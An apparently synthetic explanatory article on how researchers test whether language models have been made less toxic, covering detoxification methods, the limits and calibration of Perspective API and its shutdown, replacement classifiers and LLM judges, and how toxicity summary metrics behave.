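# Testing whether language models have been made less toxic, across topics and on held-out prompts

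## What detoxification is and what a test of it consists of

Detoxification means changing a language model, its training data or the way a program selects words from it, so that it writes less toxic text. Most tests define toxic text as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable language likely to make someone leave a discussion. This definition comes from Perspective API, a comment-scoring service by Google's unit Jigsaw. Language models learn such language from the web pages in their training data and can reproduce it even after a harmless prompt.

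A language model given the opening "After the council voted to close the library, people said the mayor was" may continue with "wrong to ignore the petition" on one run and "a pathetic fool who should crawl back under a rock" on the next. Both continuations criticise the mayor, but only the second is toxic. If an engineer adjusts the model to make it less toxic and a single run then produces the first continuation, that proves almost nothing, because the unadjusted model sometimes wrote the same words. A convincing test would have to show that abuse has become rarer over many runs, including runs from openings not used in the adjustment and on subjects far from town councils. Human readers would have to agree with the software that counts the abuse, and the model should still be able to write that the mayor was wrong.

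### How a model continues a prompt

The opening is the prompt, and the text the model adds is the continuation. A model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program draws one token at random according to those probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. The probability of a whole text of $n$ tokens is therefore a product:

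$$p(s_1,\dots,s_n)=\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Two settings affect the draw. Nucleus sampling, usually set to 0.9, limits the draw to the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least 0.9. Temperature sharpens or flattens the distribution, and near zero the program picks the most likely token almost every time. Because the draw is random, a single continuation is weak evidence of how a model behaves. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), which set the pattern for most later tests, therefore sampled 25 continuations of up to 20 tokens for each prompt. OpenAI's GPT-2 produced at least one toxic continuation for 48% of the prompts that were not themselves toxic.

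The same probabilities measure how well a model predicts text that somebody else wrote. Loss is the average surprise per token, and perplexity is its exponential:

$$\text{loss}=-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ln p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1}),\qquad \text{perplexity}=e^{\text{loss}}$$

For example, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, trained a model whose loss on ordinary web text was 2.40 per token. This gives a perplexity of $e^{2.40}\approx 11$, as if the model were choosing among 11 equally likely tokens at each step. Lower loss and perplexity are better.

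### The families of method

Every detoxification method takes its notion of toxicity from a source, such as a classifier, a list of bad words, or a set of example sentences. The method can then overfit by learning the quirks of that source instead of toxicity in general. The families of methods below differ mainly in where they use the source.

Some methods clean the training data. Welbl and colleagues removed web documents that Perspective API scored above a threshold, and their strictest threshold left 22% of the collection. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, instead have a language model rewrite toxic sentences and keep the candidate that best combines a low toxicity score with closeness to the original. Either way, the classifier's mistakes affect the trained model, including cases where it scores harmless text as toxic. Filtering may not be the best first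 step. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) reports that adding toxic text to the pretraining data made the model more toxic before steering but, up to a point, less toxic after it.

Other methods train an existing model further. Fine-tuning uses chosen text, such as non-toxic documents. Reinforcement learning scores the model's outputs with a reward model and makes high-scoring outputs more probable. Preference optimisation uses pairs of sentences, raising the probability of the acceptable one relative to the toxic one, with a copy of the original model as a reference to limit how far the model changes. If the pairs differ mostly in their swear words, the model may learn little beyond avoiding swear words. Similarly, if a reward model fails to detect some kinds of toxicity, the model trained with it may keep producing them.

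Steering leaves the trained model alone and interferes with the draw. DExperts, a method from 2021 that Surana, Rathod and Kurra Satishkumar (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Toxicity in Large Language Models*, replicated, runs two helper models beside the base model: an "expert" trained on non-toxic comments and an "anti-expert" trained on toxic ones. At each step it computes

$$\log P = \log P_{\text{base}}+\alpha\,(\log P_{\text{expert}}-\log P_{\text{anti}})$$

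and rescales the result so that the probabilities add up to 1. With $\alpha=1.5$, their setting, a token three times as probable under the expert as under the anti-expert has its weight multiplied by about 5. The helpers can only push against the sort of abuse they trained on. Steering can also consult a toxicity scorer directly, by drawing several continuations and keeping the one with the lowest score, for instance. The risk then is overfitting to the scorer.

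The last family of methods edits the model's weights or its activations, the intermediate numbers it computes while running. *Projecting Out the Malice* (Duan, Yin and colleagues, 2026) presents GLOSS, which compares the activations for 500 pairs of toxic and non-toxic sentences and finds the directions in which they differ. It keeps the directions most closely tied to words on a bad-word list, then removes them from the weights. Using a list takes little effort, but it makes the edit target open profanity more than contempt expressed in polite words. Duan and colleagues note that another toxicity signal could replace the list.

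### The five parts of a test

A test of any detoxification method has five parts: the text used to build the method, the prompts, the toxicity scorer, the number that summarises the scores, and a check that the model is still useful. The experiment by Shao and colleagues has all five. They built their method on a collection of hate speech, from which they took the categories of gender, sexual orientation, race and religion. Their prompts came from ToxiGen, a set of machine-written statements about minority groups, many of them hostile but without slurs. These prompts also covered disability, which was not among the categories used to build the method. The scorer was Detoxify, an open-source classifier. They summarised the scores with toxicity probability, which is the share of prompts with at least one continuation out of 25 scoring above 0.5, and with the average of the highest scores.

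On GPT-2 XL, the toxicity probability fell from 0.54 to 0.18 for the categories in the building text and from 0.40 to 0.19 for disability. The detoxified model did worse on the usefulness checks. Perplexity rose from 17.5 to 21.5, and the score for distinct three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.22, which means the model repeated itself far more. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many school and university subjects, fell by one percentage point.

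Other experiments from 2026 fill the five places differently. The table includes two that come up again below, from *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (Saglam and Kalogerias, 2026) and *Cleansing the Artificial Mind* (Zhang, Jiang and Zou, 2026).

| Study | Text used to build the method | Prompts | Scorer | Summary number | Usefulness check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
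| Shao and colleagues | Hate speech in four categories, rewritten | ToxiGen | Detoxify | Toxicity probability; average highest score | Perplexity, variety of wording, MMLU |
| Duan and colleagues | 500 sentence pairs and a bad-word list | RealToxicityPrompts and a multilingual counterpart | Detoxify | Toxicity score | Perplexity, fluency, consistency |
| Saglam and Kalogerias | None; a scorer guides each continuation | Hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, and two other sets | Perspective API, with a second check by Detoxify | Highest and mean score over three continuations; share of prompts with a toxic one | Perplexity |
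| Zhang and colleagues | Models' own toxic sentences and rewrites, from 20,000 ToxiGen samples | 4,000 other ToxiGen samples | Perspective API | Share of toxic outputs; highest scores | Perplexity, MMLU, school mathematics |
| Surana and colleagues | Toxic and non-toxic online comments | RealToxicityPrompts, then ToxiGen | Perspective API | Share of outputs scoring below 0.5 | Time per continuation |

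A test should keep the text used to build the method separate from the text used to evaluate it. The first group includes any text that guided a choice, including the choice of strength settings, which is easy to overlook. *UniDetox* (Lu, Isonuma and colleagues, 2025) tuned its strength settings on 896 ToxiGen examples and reported results on 940 others. The test examples were new, but they came from the same source as the tuning examples.

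A detoxification method can also use the same scorer that later grades it. Saglam and Kalogerias adjust the numerical representation of the prompt until Perspective API scores the continuation below 0.5, then grade with Perspective API by counting the prompts that still give a score above 0.5. On GPT-2 Large, their method left 0.3% of prompts with a toxic continuation, the lowest share in the comparison by a wide margin, but two rival methods had lower average toxicity scores. The method is excellent at getting scores below the threshold, which is a narrower achievement than producing the least toxic text. Saglam and Kalogerias acknowledge that the method has access to the grader, and when they graded again with Detoxify, it still reduced toxicity more than its rivals at similar perplexity. Welbl and colleagues had avoided the problem in 2021 by filtering outputs with their own classifier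 and grading with Perspective API.

The usefulness check also needs scrutiny, because "perplexity" can refer to two different measurements. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* (2026) measures the perplexity of Wikipedia text under the treated model, which shows how well that model still predicts ordinary prose. Lu and colleagues measure the perplexity of the treated model's own output under a second model. This shows how fluent the output is, but dull text scores well on it. When Shao and colleagues ran UniDetox on GPT-2 XL, this perplexity improved from 17.5 to 11.3, while the variety of three-word sequences fell from 0.46 to 0.37. Human readers can also miss the damage. In Welbl and colleagues' 2021 experiments, the strictest filtering raised the loss to roughly that of a model a third the size, but it hardly changed how grammatical or comprehensible people judged the continuations to be.

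The same detoxification method can produce very different results when the parts of the test change. Surana and colleagues ran DExperts on GPT-2 Small and saw toxic outputs fall from 4.2% to zero. In the comparison by Saglam and Kalogerias, DExperts on GPT-2 Large only reduced the share of prompts with a toxic continuation from 64% to 56%. The tests differed in nearly every respect, including model size. The first drew one continuation per prompt at temperature 1, from prompts that were mostly harmless. The second drew three per prompt at temperature 0.1, from the 1,199 prompts most likely to provoke abuse. At a temperature that low, the model usually picks the most likely token, and a moderate adjustment from the helper models may not change which token that is. Both figures are valid, but the finding that DExperts removed all toxicity applies only to the prompts and sampling method used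 in the first test.

In the replication, 1.5% of the steered model's outputs on ToxiGen prompts were toxic, which Surana and colleagues interpret as a failure to generalise to veiled hate. They do not report results for the unsteered model on those prompts, so we cannot tell whether steering reduced toxicity there, or by how much.

### Rewriting toxic sentences is a separate task

"Text detoxification" usually means rewriting a toxic sentence as a polite one, which is a different task from making a language model less toxic. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (Dan, Beniwal and Hartvigsen, 2026) treats rewriting toxic text, classifying it and testing what models generate as three tasks, each with its own datasets. One example from PAN's *Multilingual Text Detoxification (TextDetox) 2025* (2025), a competition in 15 languages, turns a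 profane demand to delete a page and shut up into "delete the page".

The PAN competition scores each rewrite between 0 and 1 for non-toxicity, preserved content and fluency, and multiplies the three scores. A system therefore scores poorly if it copies its input, which leaves the toxicity in, or if it answers every insult with an unrelated polite sentence, which loses the content. PAN also restricts the task to openly rude sentences that have some neutral content to save, since a purely hateful sentence has no polite version with the same meaning.

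None of this applies directly to a model that continues prompts, because a continuation has no original sentence whose meaning it should keep. Tests of these models therefore need their own check of usefulness. The two literatures still share some measures. Zhang and colleagues, for example, use both the rewriting measures and the share of toxic outputs, but a high score on the rewriting measures is not evidence that a model has become less likely to write abuse unprompted.

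### Which models researchers test

Most of the models in these experiments are small, old or both. GPT-2 dates from 2019, but Surana and colleagues, Saglam and Kalogerias, and Shao and colleagues still used it in 2026, along with LLaMA-2, OPT and Falcon, all from 2022 or 2023. *Do Prompts Guarantee Safety?* uses GPT-2 Medium, GPT-J and two versions of Mistral-7B. Duan and colleagues used somewhat newer models, editing versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 with up to 14 billion parameters. *TriEval* (2026), a testing pipeline that replaces Perspective API with a language model as judge, similarly criticizes the original RealToxicityPrompts study for covering only the models of its day.

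Nearly all of these are base models, which have learned to continue text but not how to treat a user. Saglam and Kalogerias choose them because, without safety training, they produce more toxic text, which leaves more to reduce. Using old models also allows comparison with earlier papers, and several methods depend on components made for GPT-2. But the public mostly uses chat models, which developers have trained to follow instructions and avoid abusive language, so a reduction in GPT-2's toxicity is weak evidence that a method would work on them.

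Zhang and colleagues tested four small chat models. Treatment reduced the share of toxic outputs on ToxiGen prompts from between 34% and 40% to between 8% and 22%. The models had safety training, but ToxiGen is a stress test, so the high starting shares are weak evidence of how toxic the models are in everyday use. The untreated outputs of one model, Llama 3.1 8B, also had a perplexity of only 1.85, low enough to suggest very repetitive text, so part of its toxicity may come from repeating the prompts. Chat models are also harder to assess with tests designed around continuations, because they can refuse to answer and a toxicity scorer will normally count a polite refusal as clean text.

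## What a toxicity score measures

Perspective API began as a tool for people who run comment sections. *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021) traces it to a meeting between Jigsaw's developers and women targeted by Gamergate, a harassment campaign in the video game world. The developers concluded that abuse drives people out of conversations, and cited a survey in which 27% of American internet users had decided against posting something after seeing someone else harassed. This is why the definition of toxicity mentions leaving a discussion. A newspaper's moderators could use the scores to decide which comments to read first, and then judge those comments themselves. Tests of language models use the same scores, usually without a person judging the text afterwards.

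### Hard cases for the definition

Perspective's definition of toxicity combines a manner of speaking (rude, disrespectful or unreasonable) with an effect on a reader (leaving the discussion), but comments often have one without the other.

Suppose a gay man greets his friends with a slur that strangers have shouted at him. Nobody in the group will leave over it, so the greeting is not toxic, but the same words from a stranger would be. Perspective receives only the words. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), a critical review of a decade of research with the tool, cites studies in which it flagged reclaimed slurs disproportionately. When a language model writes the greeting, there is no speaker whose identity could settle whether it is toxic. Welbl and colleagues thought it unsafe for a model to write such words at all, but accepted that this rule would be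 wrong for some applications.

Quotation raises a similar problem. "The league fined him for calling the referee a worthless animal" repeats an insult to report it. The people Welbl and colleagues hired to rate model outputs found it unclear whether quoting abuse counted as toxic, even when the writer quoted it to disagree. They were also unsure about rudeness towards hateful groups such as Nazis. A reply like "Only a coward calls refugees vermin" is counterspeech, meaning speech that answers hate. It is rude to the person it addresses and may drive that person away, so on a literal reading it is toxic, although its author is defending people from abuse. Hartmann and colleagues cite evidence that Perspective labels counterspeech as hateful.

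Polite contempt produces the opposite error. "We should be kind to these people, but it would be no kindness to pretend they can govern themselves" contains no rude words, but it is disrespectful and might well make a member of the group leave the discussion, so the definition covers it. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Perspective tends to miss such text because recognising it takes background knowledge. A detoxification method that replaced open insults with sentences like this would therefore appear to work.

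More context would settle some of these cases, sometimes by showing that the text is toxic. In *A study towards contextual understanding of toxicity in online conversations*, raters judged a higher proportion of comments toxic when they could see the context. Welbl and colleagues gave their raters an example of how context can change a judgment. If the prompt is "Poor people don't deserve to live" and the model adds "in nice houses", the continuation is harmless by itself but completes a toxic statement. The usual automatic test scores the continuation without the prompt.

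The premise that toxic comments make people leave is also doubtful as a general rule. Hartmann and colleagues cite an experiment in which removing toxic posts from people's social media feeds reduced the time they spent there, and a finding that toxic conversations on Twitter grew larger and deeper than others. Abuse evidently repels some readers and holds the attention of others, so whether a comment is "likely to make someone leave" depends on the reader.

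### From human labels to a number

Perspective predicts the labels that human raters would give, without observing whether anyone leaves. The raters' instructions differ from the public definition. The definition requires both the manner and the effect, but Hartmann and colleagues found that the annotation scheme accepts either one alone. For example, the instructions that Welbl and colleagues adapted from Jigsaw describe toxic text as "rude, disrespectful, unreasonable, or otherwise somewhat likely to make a user leave". *From Fallback to Frontline* (2026), which tests whether language models can rate comments from a given group's point of view, uses an even broader rating form, on which any profanity, insult or threat makes a comment toxic. On that form "that was bloody brilliant" could count as toxic, although hardly anyone would leave a discussion over it.

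Raters also differ. In *Designing toxic content classification for a diversity of perspectives* (2021), participants who agreed that a comment was toxic still disagreed about whether it was, for example, a threat or an insult. People's ratings were also associated with their experience of harassment. Jigsaw did not document who its raters were. Hartmann and colleagues therefore argue that outsiders can measure the tool's biases but cannot trace them to the raters, the instructions or the choice of comments.

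Jigsaw trained a classifier on the labels. The version that Gehman and colleagues used in 2020 was trained on comments from Wikipedia, the *New York Times* and other news sites, and had an AUC of 0.97. This means that a randomly chosen toxic comment from the test data scores higher than a randomly chosen non-toxic one 97% of the time. Perspective also returns separate scores for severe toxicity, insults, profanity, threats and attacks on identity, but most research uses only the toxicity score.

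That score runs from 0 to 1 and measures how certain the classifier is that a text is toxic, though it is easily mistaken for a measure of severity. As Welbl and colleagues explain, text that scores 0.7 is not necessarily worse than text that scores 0.5. A serious threat in unusual wording can score lower than a routine swear word.

### Whether the score is a probability

Gehman and colleagues wrote that the score can be read as a probability of toxicity because Jigsaw had calibrated it with isotonic regression. This technique uses labelled texts to adjust the classifier's raw outputs, without changing their order, so that about 70% of the texts scoring near 0.7 are toxic, and likewise at other scores. Welbl and colleagues also call the score calibrated, and *How Toxic Can You Get?* (2025), which presents a method for finding prompts that provoke abuse, repeats the claim, citing Gehman and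 colleagues. Hartmann and colleagues reject the claim, writing that the score does not correspond to any real-world quantity, whether prevalence, severity or agreement among raters.

Both sides have a point, because calibration holds only for a particular collection of texts. According to Hartmann and colleagues, Jigsaw's documentation describes normalising scores on a collection that was half toxic and half not. Almost no real collection looks like that. If $s$ is a score with the right meaning on the balanced collection, and $\pi$ is the share of toxic texts in the collection one actually cares about, then the chance $p$ that a text with this score is toxic follows from Bayes' rule:

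$$\frac{p}{1-p}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\pi}{1-\pi}$$

When half the texts are toxic, $p$ equals $s$, but when one in ten is toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has about a 0.2 chance of being toxic. The formula assumes that toxic and harmless texts each look as they did in the balanced collection. That is optimistic for machine-written text, so the formula is a better guide to the direction of the error than to its size.

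Vidgen, Staton and colleagues (2020), in *Recalibrating classifiers for interpretable abusive content detection*, measured the error in Perspective scores on tweets sent to candidates in Britain's 2017 general election. They drew 1,000 tweets spread evenly over the range of scores, had five trained annotators label each one, and took the majority verdict. A score of about 0.7 corresponded to a 0.2 chance of toxicity. The scores ranked the tweets sensibly (AUC 0.899) but were poor as probabilities. On tweets held out for checking, the mean squared difference between score and verdict was 0.25, the same as answering 0.5 every time. A correction fitted to the other tweets reduced it to 0.06. The researchers understood that Jigsaw calibrated mainly to keep 0.8 a useful cut-off for moderators through successive updates, which is a more modest aim than producing true probabilities.

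If toxicity scores were calibrated probabilities for a model's output, the sum of the scores of 1,000 continuations would estimate how many were toxic, and a score above 0.5 would mean "more likely toxic than not". Halving the average score would halve the expected number of toxic texts. Without calibration, the scores only rank texts from less to more toxic. A large fall in scores still suggests that toxicity has fallen, but it doesn't show by how much.

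Detoxification also makes the calibration worse, because it lowers $\pi$. If one text in ten is toxic, the formula gives a text that scores 0.75 a 0.25 chance of being toxic. If one in a hundred is toxic, that chance falls to 0.03. So the better a method works, the larger the share of the remaining high scores that should be false alarms.

### What human raters found in detoxified text

Welbl and colleagues' experiment comparing human ratings with Perspective scores supports this. They prepared 300 continuations from the untreated model and 300 from each detoxified version, and at least three people from a pool of 49 rated each continuation. Because high scores are rare after treatment, the researchers oversampled high-scoring texts and corrected for this in the averages. Raters saw the prompt and judged whether the continuation added to its toxicity.

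Agreement among the raters, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.49 for the untreated model and 0.48 overall, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. This is modest but normal for the task. Vidgen and colleagues' annotators reached 0.37 on a similar statistic, and each called between 12 and 103 of the same 1,000 tweets toxic. Because one person's judgment of a text is weak evidence, it is important to average the judgments of several raters.

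Human ratings confirmed that detoxification reduced average toxicity, and methods with lower Perspective scores generally had lower human ratings too. But after strong detoxification, people judged most of the continuations that scored above 0.75 to be harmless. The rank correlation between scores and human ratings fell from 0.49 for the untreated model to 0.30 for the model with the most strictly filtered training data, and to 0.17 when a filter on the output was added. With PPLM, which steers the model's internal activations away from toxicity while it writes, the correlation rose to 0.59. The samples of high-scoring continuations were also small, with only three scoring 0.75 or more when all three methods were combined.

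Texts that mention certain identities made up a disproportionate share of the false alarms. The word "gay" appeared in 0.7% of the untreated model's outputs and in 4.1% of those that scored above 0.5. For the strictly filtered model, 30.2% of the outputs above 0.5 contained it. That figure is not an error rate. In a rough check, one of the researchers read 50 continuations and judged 32% to be false alarms, 34% toxic, and the rest unclear. The figure also doesn't show that the filtered model wrote about gay people more often, because filtering removes many of the other texts that would have scored above 0.5.

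The bias comes from the training comments, in which people attack some groups so often that the groups' names become a statistical sign of abuse. In slides about this problem, Jigsaw showed that a naively trained model gave "The Gay and Lesbian Film Festival starts today" a toxicity score of 0.82. To reduce the bias, Jigsaw added non-toxic sentences from Wikipedia to the training data, but Welbl and colleagues' results, from several years later, suggest that this only partly worked.

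Dialect also distorts automatic toxicity scores. Welbl and colleagues used tweets as prompts, some in African-American English and some in the English more typical of white Americans. The strictly filtered model produced at least one continuation scoring above 0.5 for 22% of the African-American English prompts and 14% of the others. Human raters, who judged 100 continuations for each combination of model and dialect, found similar levels of toxicity for both dialects.

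Some false alarms come from the design of the test. A limit of 20 tokens can cut a word in half, and if "assistant" becomes "ass", the score jumps. Welbl and colleagues therefore gave their raters longer continuations, trimmed to whole sentences, and found that scores and human ratings tended to agree better on longer texts. Machine-written text is also harder for Perspective to score than the comments it was trained on. Three members of Gehman's team checked 100 web documents and 100 GPT-2 outputs, and their judgements agreed with the scores on 88% of the documents but only 80% of the outputs.

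### Using one scorer as both filter and grader

Human ratings of this kind are rare. They cost money, and more than three in five of Welbl and colleagues' raters said the work affected their well-being more than similar tasks without toxic text. Most studies rely on the scorer alone, which makes the evaluation circular if the same scorer was used to make the model less toxic.

Suppose an engineer uses Perspective to filter the training data, and it wrongly flags a harmless article about a gay film festival. The filter removes the article and thousands like it, and the trained model writes less about such subjects. If the engineer then scores the model with Perspective, the average score falls, partly because the model produces less abuse and partly because it produces fewer harmless texts that Perspective would wrongly flag. The score can't be used to separate these two effects, so, as Hartmann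 and colleagues point out, it can't show what the filter removed.

Developers commonly use Perspective both to make models less toxic and to measure the result. Lucy Vasserman, who led engineering at Jigsaw, told Tech Brew's *How Google’s forum moderation tool makes AI chatbots nicer* (2023) that Google, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic had used it both to evaluate their models' output and to reduce harmful training data. Welbl and colleagues kept Perspective out of their output filter, but even they chose it for the training data because it matched the evaluation. In the replication by Surana and colleagues, training and evaluation are linked less directly. The two helper models in DExperts learned from a dataset of comments that Jigsaw released, divided at a toxicity score of 0.5, and Jigsaw's Perspective was then used to score the result.

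A second toxicity scorer is not always independent of the first. Saglam and Kalogerias used Detoxify as a second check, but it was trained on data from three public competitions organised by Jigsaw, which also developed Perspective, so the two classifiers are likely to share many mistakes. Agreement between them is evidence that a result doesn't come from a quirk of one classifier, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't come from errors in the labels used to train both.

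Hartmann and colleagues go further and argue that the loop amplifies errors, because a model that inherits Perspective's biases will do well on tests derived from Perspective. The mechanism is plausible, but they acknowledge that their evidence is qualitative. They did not measure how much an error grows from one round to the next.

### Silent changes to the scorer

Even a biased scorer would allow comparisons over time if it stayed the same, but Jigsaw retrained Perspective as language changed. The updates had no version numbers that a researcher could cite, and Jigsaw announced only some of them.

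To measure the consequences, Pozzobon, Ermis and colleagues rescored the prompts of RealToxicityPrompts with Perspective in February 2023 (*On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research*, 2023). The prompts had not changed since 2020, but the number that scored above 0.5 had fallen from 21,744 to 11,676. They report a net fall of 49%, although these counts give 46%. About 10,000 prompts had moved from toxic to non-toxic, and 232 had moved the other way. Of the dataset's 25,000 full sentences that originally scored 0.75 or more, only 5,228 still did.

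Pozzobon and colleagues then rescored the stored outputs of 37 models on HELM, a public leaderboard from Stanford University that had been running for only about six months. The share of toxic outputs changed for 13 models, which caused 24 changes of rank. OpenAI's text-curie-001 moved from 35th place to 23rd. The top-ranked models, which had the least toxic output, were hardly affected.

The most damaging example for detoxification research is UDDIA, a method from 2022. Its expected maximum toxicity, the average of the highest score for each prompt, was 33.2% at publication and 23.6% when Pozzobon and colleagues rescored the same outputs a few months later. A rival method that scored 25% on the newer version of Perspective would have seemed comfortably better than UDDIA when compared with the published figure, but it would have been slightly worse. No simple correction would fix this, because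 rescoring did not change every method's score equally. Relative to the other methods, UDDIA looked more toxic after rescoring, and a method that trains GPT-2 further on non-toxic text looked less toxic.

They advised rescoring all the texts in a comparison, publishing model outputs with the date of scoring, and treating old results without published outputs as not safely comparable. This advice applies to any comparison of Perspective scores from different papers, including scores from before 2023 that still serve as baselines.

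### The closure of Perspective

Researchers will soon be unable to follow the advice to rescore, because Perspective's last day of service is 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Jigsaw says it is ending the service because AI has advanced and there is less demand for a separate tool of this kind. It offers no help with migration and names no successor, pointing only to "various tools" that Perspective inspired.

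The closure affects a large body of work. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that used or studied Perspective. Of these, 83 used it as a baseline for other classifiers, 61 to grade language models, 50 to study online discussion and 29 to filter training data. The other 18 critiqued the tool itself. Perspective was free, fast and available in 18 languages, and once the main benchmarks depended on it, researchers had another reason to use it. As late as January 2026, *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) used Perspective to grade models such as Llama 3.1 and Gemma, partly because of its established credibility in academic research.

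Hartmann and colleagues conclude that Perspective was never fit for this central role. Their case is strong on reproducibility, where Pozzobon and colleagues' figures leave little doubt. It is less decisive on accuracy, because they note that Perspective outperformed academic hate speech classifiers in realistic conditions, though all did badly. They also note that Perspective's faults are unusually well known because Jigsaw published so much about it, so competitors that disclose less may be no better.

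To preserve something of Perspective, Hartmann and colleagues ran 77 public datasets and benchmarks through it between May and August 2026 and released the scores of 5.9 million texts. Each record has six attribute scores and the time of the query, which is the closest available substitute for a version number. The archive omits the texts, so users must fetch them from the original datasets. Researchers can use the archive to check how a new scorer differs from Perspective on the same texts. But it has no scores for anything a model writes in 2027, so a new method can't be compared directly with most published results unless someone obtains or regenerates the old outputs and scores both old and new outputs with another tool.

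### The other classifiers

Hartmann and colleagues are not satisfied with any of the obvious replacements for Perspective. They object that Detoxify inherits Jigsaw's notion of toxicity along with Jigsaw's data. Detoxify covers seven languages and, according to its documentation, scores profanity as toxic whatever the author's tone or intent. Its one clear advantage over Perspective for testing is that anyone can download a copy and run the same version years later.

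Using OpenAI's moderation endpoint, a free online service that sorts text into 13 fixed categories, would again make researchers dependent on one company, because OpenAI can change the model behind the endpoint without changing the name researchers use to call it. Guard models such as Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are language models trained to check text against a written policy, and anyone can download them. The policy can state that quotation and counterspeech are acceptable, which no Perspective user could do. Hartmann and colleagues object that whoever writes the policy now decides what toxicity means, and that researchers do not keep track of versions of their policies. A study can easily fix the second problem by publishing its policy and naming the exact model. It is harder to establish whether the policy captures what people find toxic, because that requires human ratings.

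The same approach is spreading outside research. On the support forum of Discourse, which makes forum software, a user losing access to Perspective was advised to switch to a general language model. ROOST, a non-profit that provides open safety tools, has worked with OpenAI on gpt-oss-safeguard, a model that applies the user's own policy and explains each decision. This model is a possible substitute for Perspective, but it does not reproduce Perspective's scores.

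### Language models as judges

A researcher can also score toxicity by giving a general language model a definition and asking it for a rating. *How Growing Toxicity Manifests* (2025), a study of posts about US immigration, used this method to measure severity, which neither Perspective nor Detoxify measures. It used smaller models to save money and reports a reasonably strong correlation between their ratings and human ones. It also cites an earlier finding that GPT-4 Turbo's ratings of English text aligned closely with those of human annotators.

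More exact figures come from a neighbouring task. *EUDAIMONIA* (2026) tests AI systems for undesirable behaviour towards users, using a language model to decide whether a response breaks a given rule. Six people checked 90 of these decisions, with two people on each. The model agreed with them 86.7% of the time, and they agreed with each other 88.9% of the time. Some of this agreement would happen by luck, so the study also reports Cohen's kappa,

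$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}$$

where $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ the agreement expected by chance. Kappa was 0.71 between model and people and 0.76 between people. On this task the model was nearly as consistent with a person as another person would be. The people's agreement is well above what Welbl and colleagues' raters managed on toxicity, although the two statistics differ slightly. Judging a response against a specific rule is probably easier than judging whether a text is rude enough to drive someone away, so a toxicity judge may not do as well.

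The judge's instructions matter as much as the choice of model. *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics* (2025) had three models label each text under three different prompts, giving nine labels per text. It tested whether agreement with human raters depended on the prompt, on the raters' gender, race and education, or on how much the raters disagreed with each other. *Shut Up and Let Me Enjoy My Otome* (2026), on abuse in communities around romance video games, describes both kinds of detector, including Perspective and OpenAI's endpoint as well as general models such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3. Both designs guard against a result that depends on one judge. The test can also be circular if the judge selected the training data or comes from the same family as the model being tested. As a precaution, *EUDAIMONIA* rescored its responses with judges from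 two other companies.

Agreement percentages can be especially misleading for detoxified models. If only 2% of a model's outputs are toxic, a judge that labels every output "not toxic" will match human labels 98% of the time, but its kappa will be zero. High agreement on a mixed collection of comments can also mislead, because it may come from obvious insults that the detoxified model no longer writes. Agreement on the detoxified model's own outputs is more useful, provided the sample includes enough high-scoring and borderline texts to reveal the judge's mistakes.

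## How a reduction in toxicity is computed

A typical test yields 250,000 toxicity scores, 25 for each of 10,000 prompts. A researcher summarizes them in one or two numbers for the untreated model and does the same for the treated one. Different summaries of the same scores can give very different reductions in toxicity, and one widely copied set of figures shows the effect in the wrong direction.

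### The formulas

Let $s_{ij}$ be the score of continuation $j$ of prompt $i$, with $N$ prompts and $k$ continuations of each. The usual summaries are

$$\text{mean toxicity}=\frac{1}{Nk}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{j=1}^{k}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{expected maximum toxicity}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_{j}s_{ij}$$

$$\text{toxicity probability}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\max_{j}s_{ij}>0.5\right]$$

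where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Some tests also give the toxic fraction, the share of all $Nk$ continuations that score above 0.5.

Gehman and colleagues set $k$ at 25, with up to 20 tokens per continuation, nucleus sampling at 0.9 and a threshold of 0.5. Liu, Sap and colleagues (2021) kept these settings in *DExperts*, which introduced the steering method of that name, and added a fixed random sample of 10,000 non-toxic prompts because they were concerned about users who receive abuse unexpectedly. Many later papers reuse both the settings and the sample. Pozzobon and colleagues found that the HELM leaderboard instead drew five continuations per prompt and counted identical toxic continuations once, while still dividing by five. A model that wrote the same insult five times therefore had a toxic fraction of 20% on that prompt.

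Mean toxicity depends mostly on harmless text, because most text is harmless. Suppose 98 of 100 continuations score 0.05 and two score 0.9, for a mean of 0.067. Replacing the two toxic texts with harmless ones that also score 0.05 lowers the mean by 25%. Leaving them alone and making the other 98 slightly blander, so that they score 0.03, lowers it by 29%. Toxicity probability avoids this problem, but it measures only whether each score is above the threshold. A text that drops from 0.55 to 0.45 counts as no longer toxic, while one that drops from 0.95 to 0.55 counts as no improvement. Expected maximum toxicity reflects both changes, but it uses only the highest score for each prompt, which in a well-detoxified model is often a false positive.

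### What 25 draws do to a rate

If every continuation has the same chance $p$ of being toxic, the chance of at least one toxic text in 25 is $1-(1-p)^{25}$.

| Chance per continuation | Toxicity probability over 25 |
|---|---|
| 20% | 99.6% |
| 10% | 92.8% |
| 2% | 39.7% |
| 1% | 22.2% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% |

The reported number falls roughly in step with the rate of toxic text only when toxic text is already rare. Halving the rate from 2% to 1% lowers the reported number by 44%, but halving it from 20% to 10% hardly changes the reported number.

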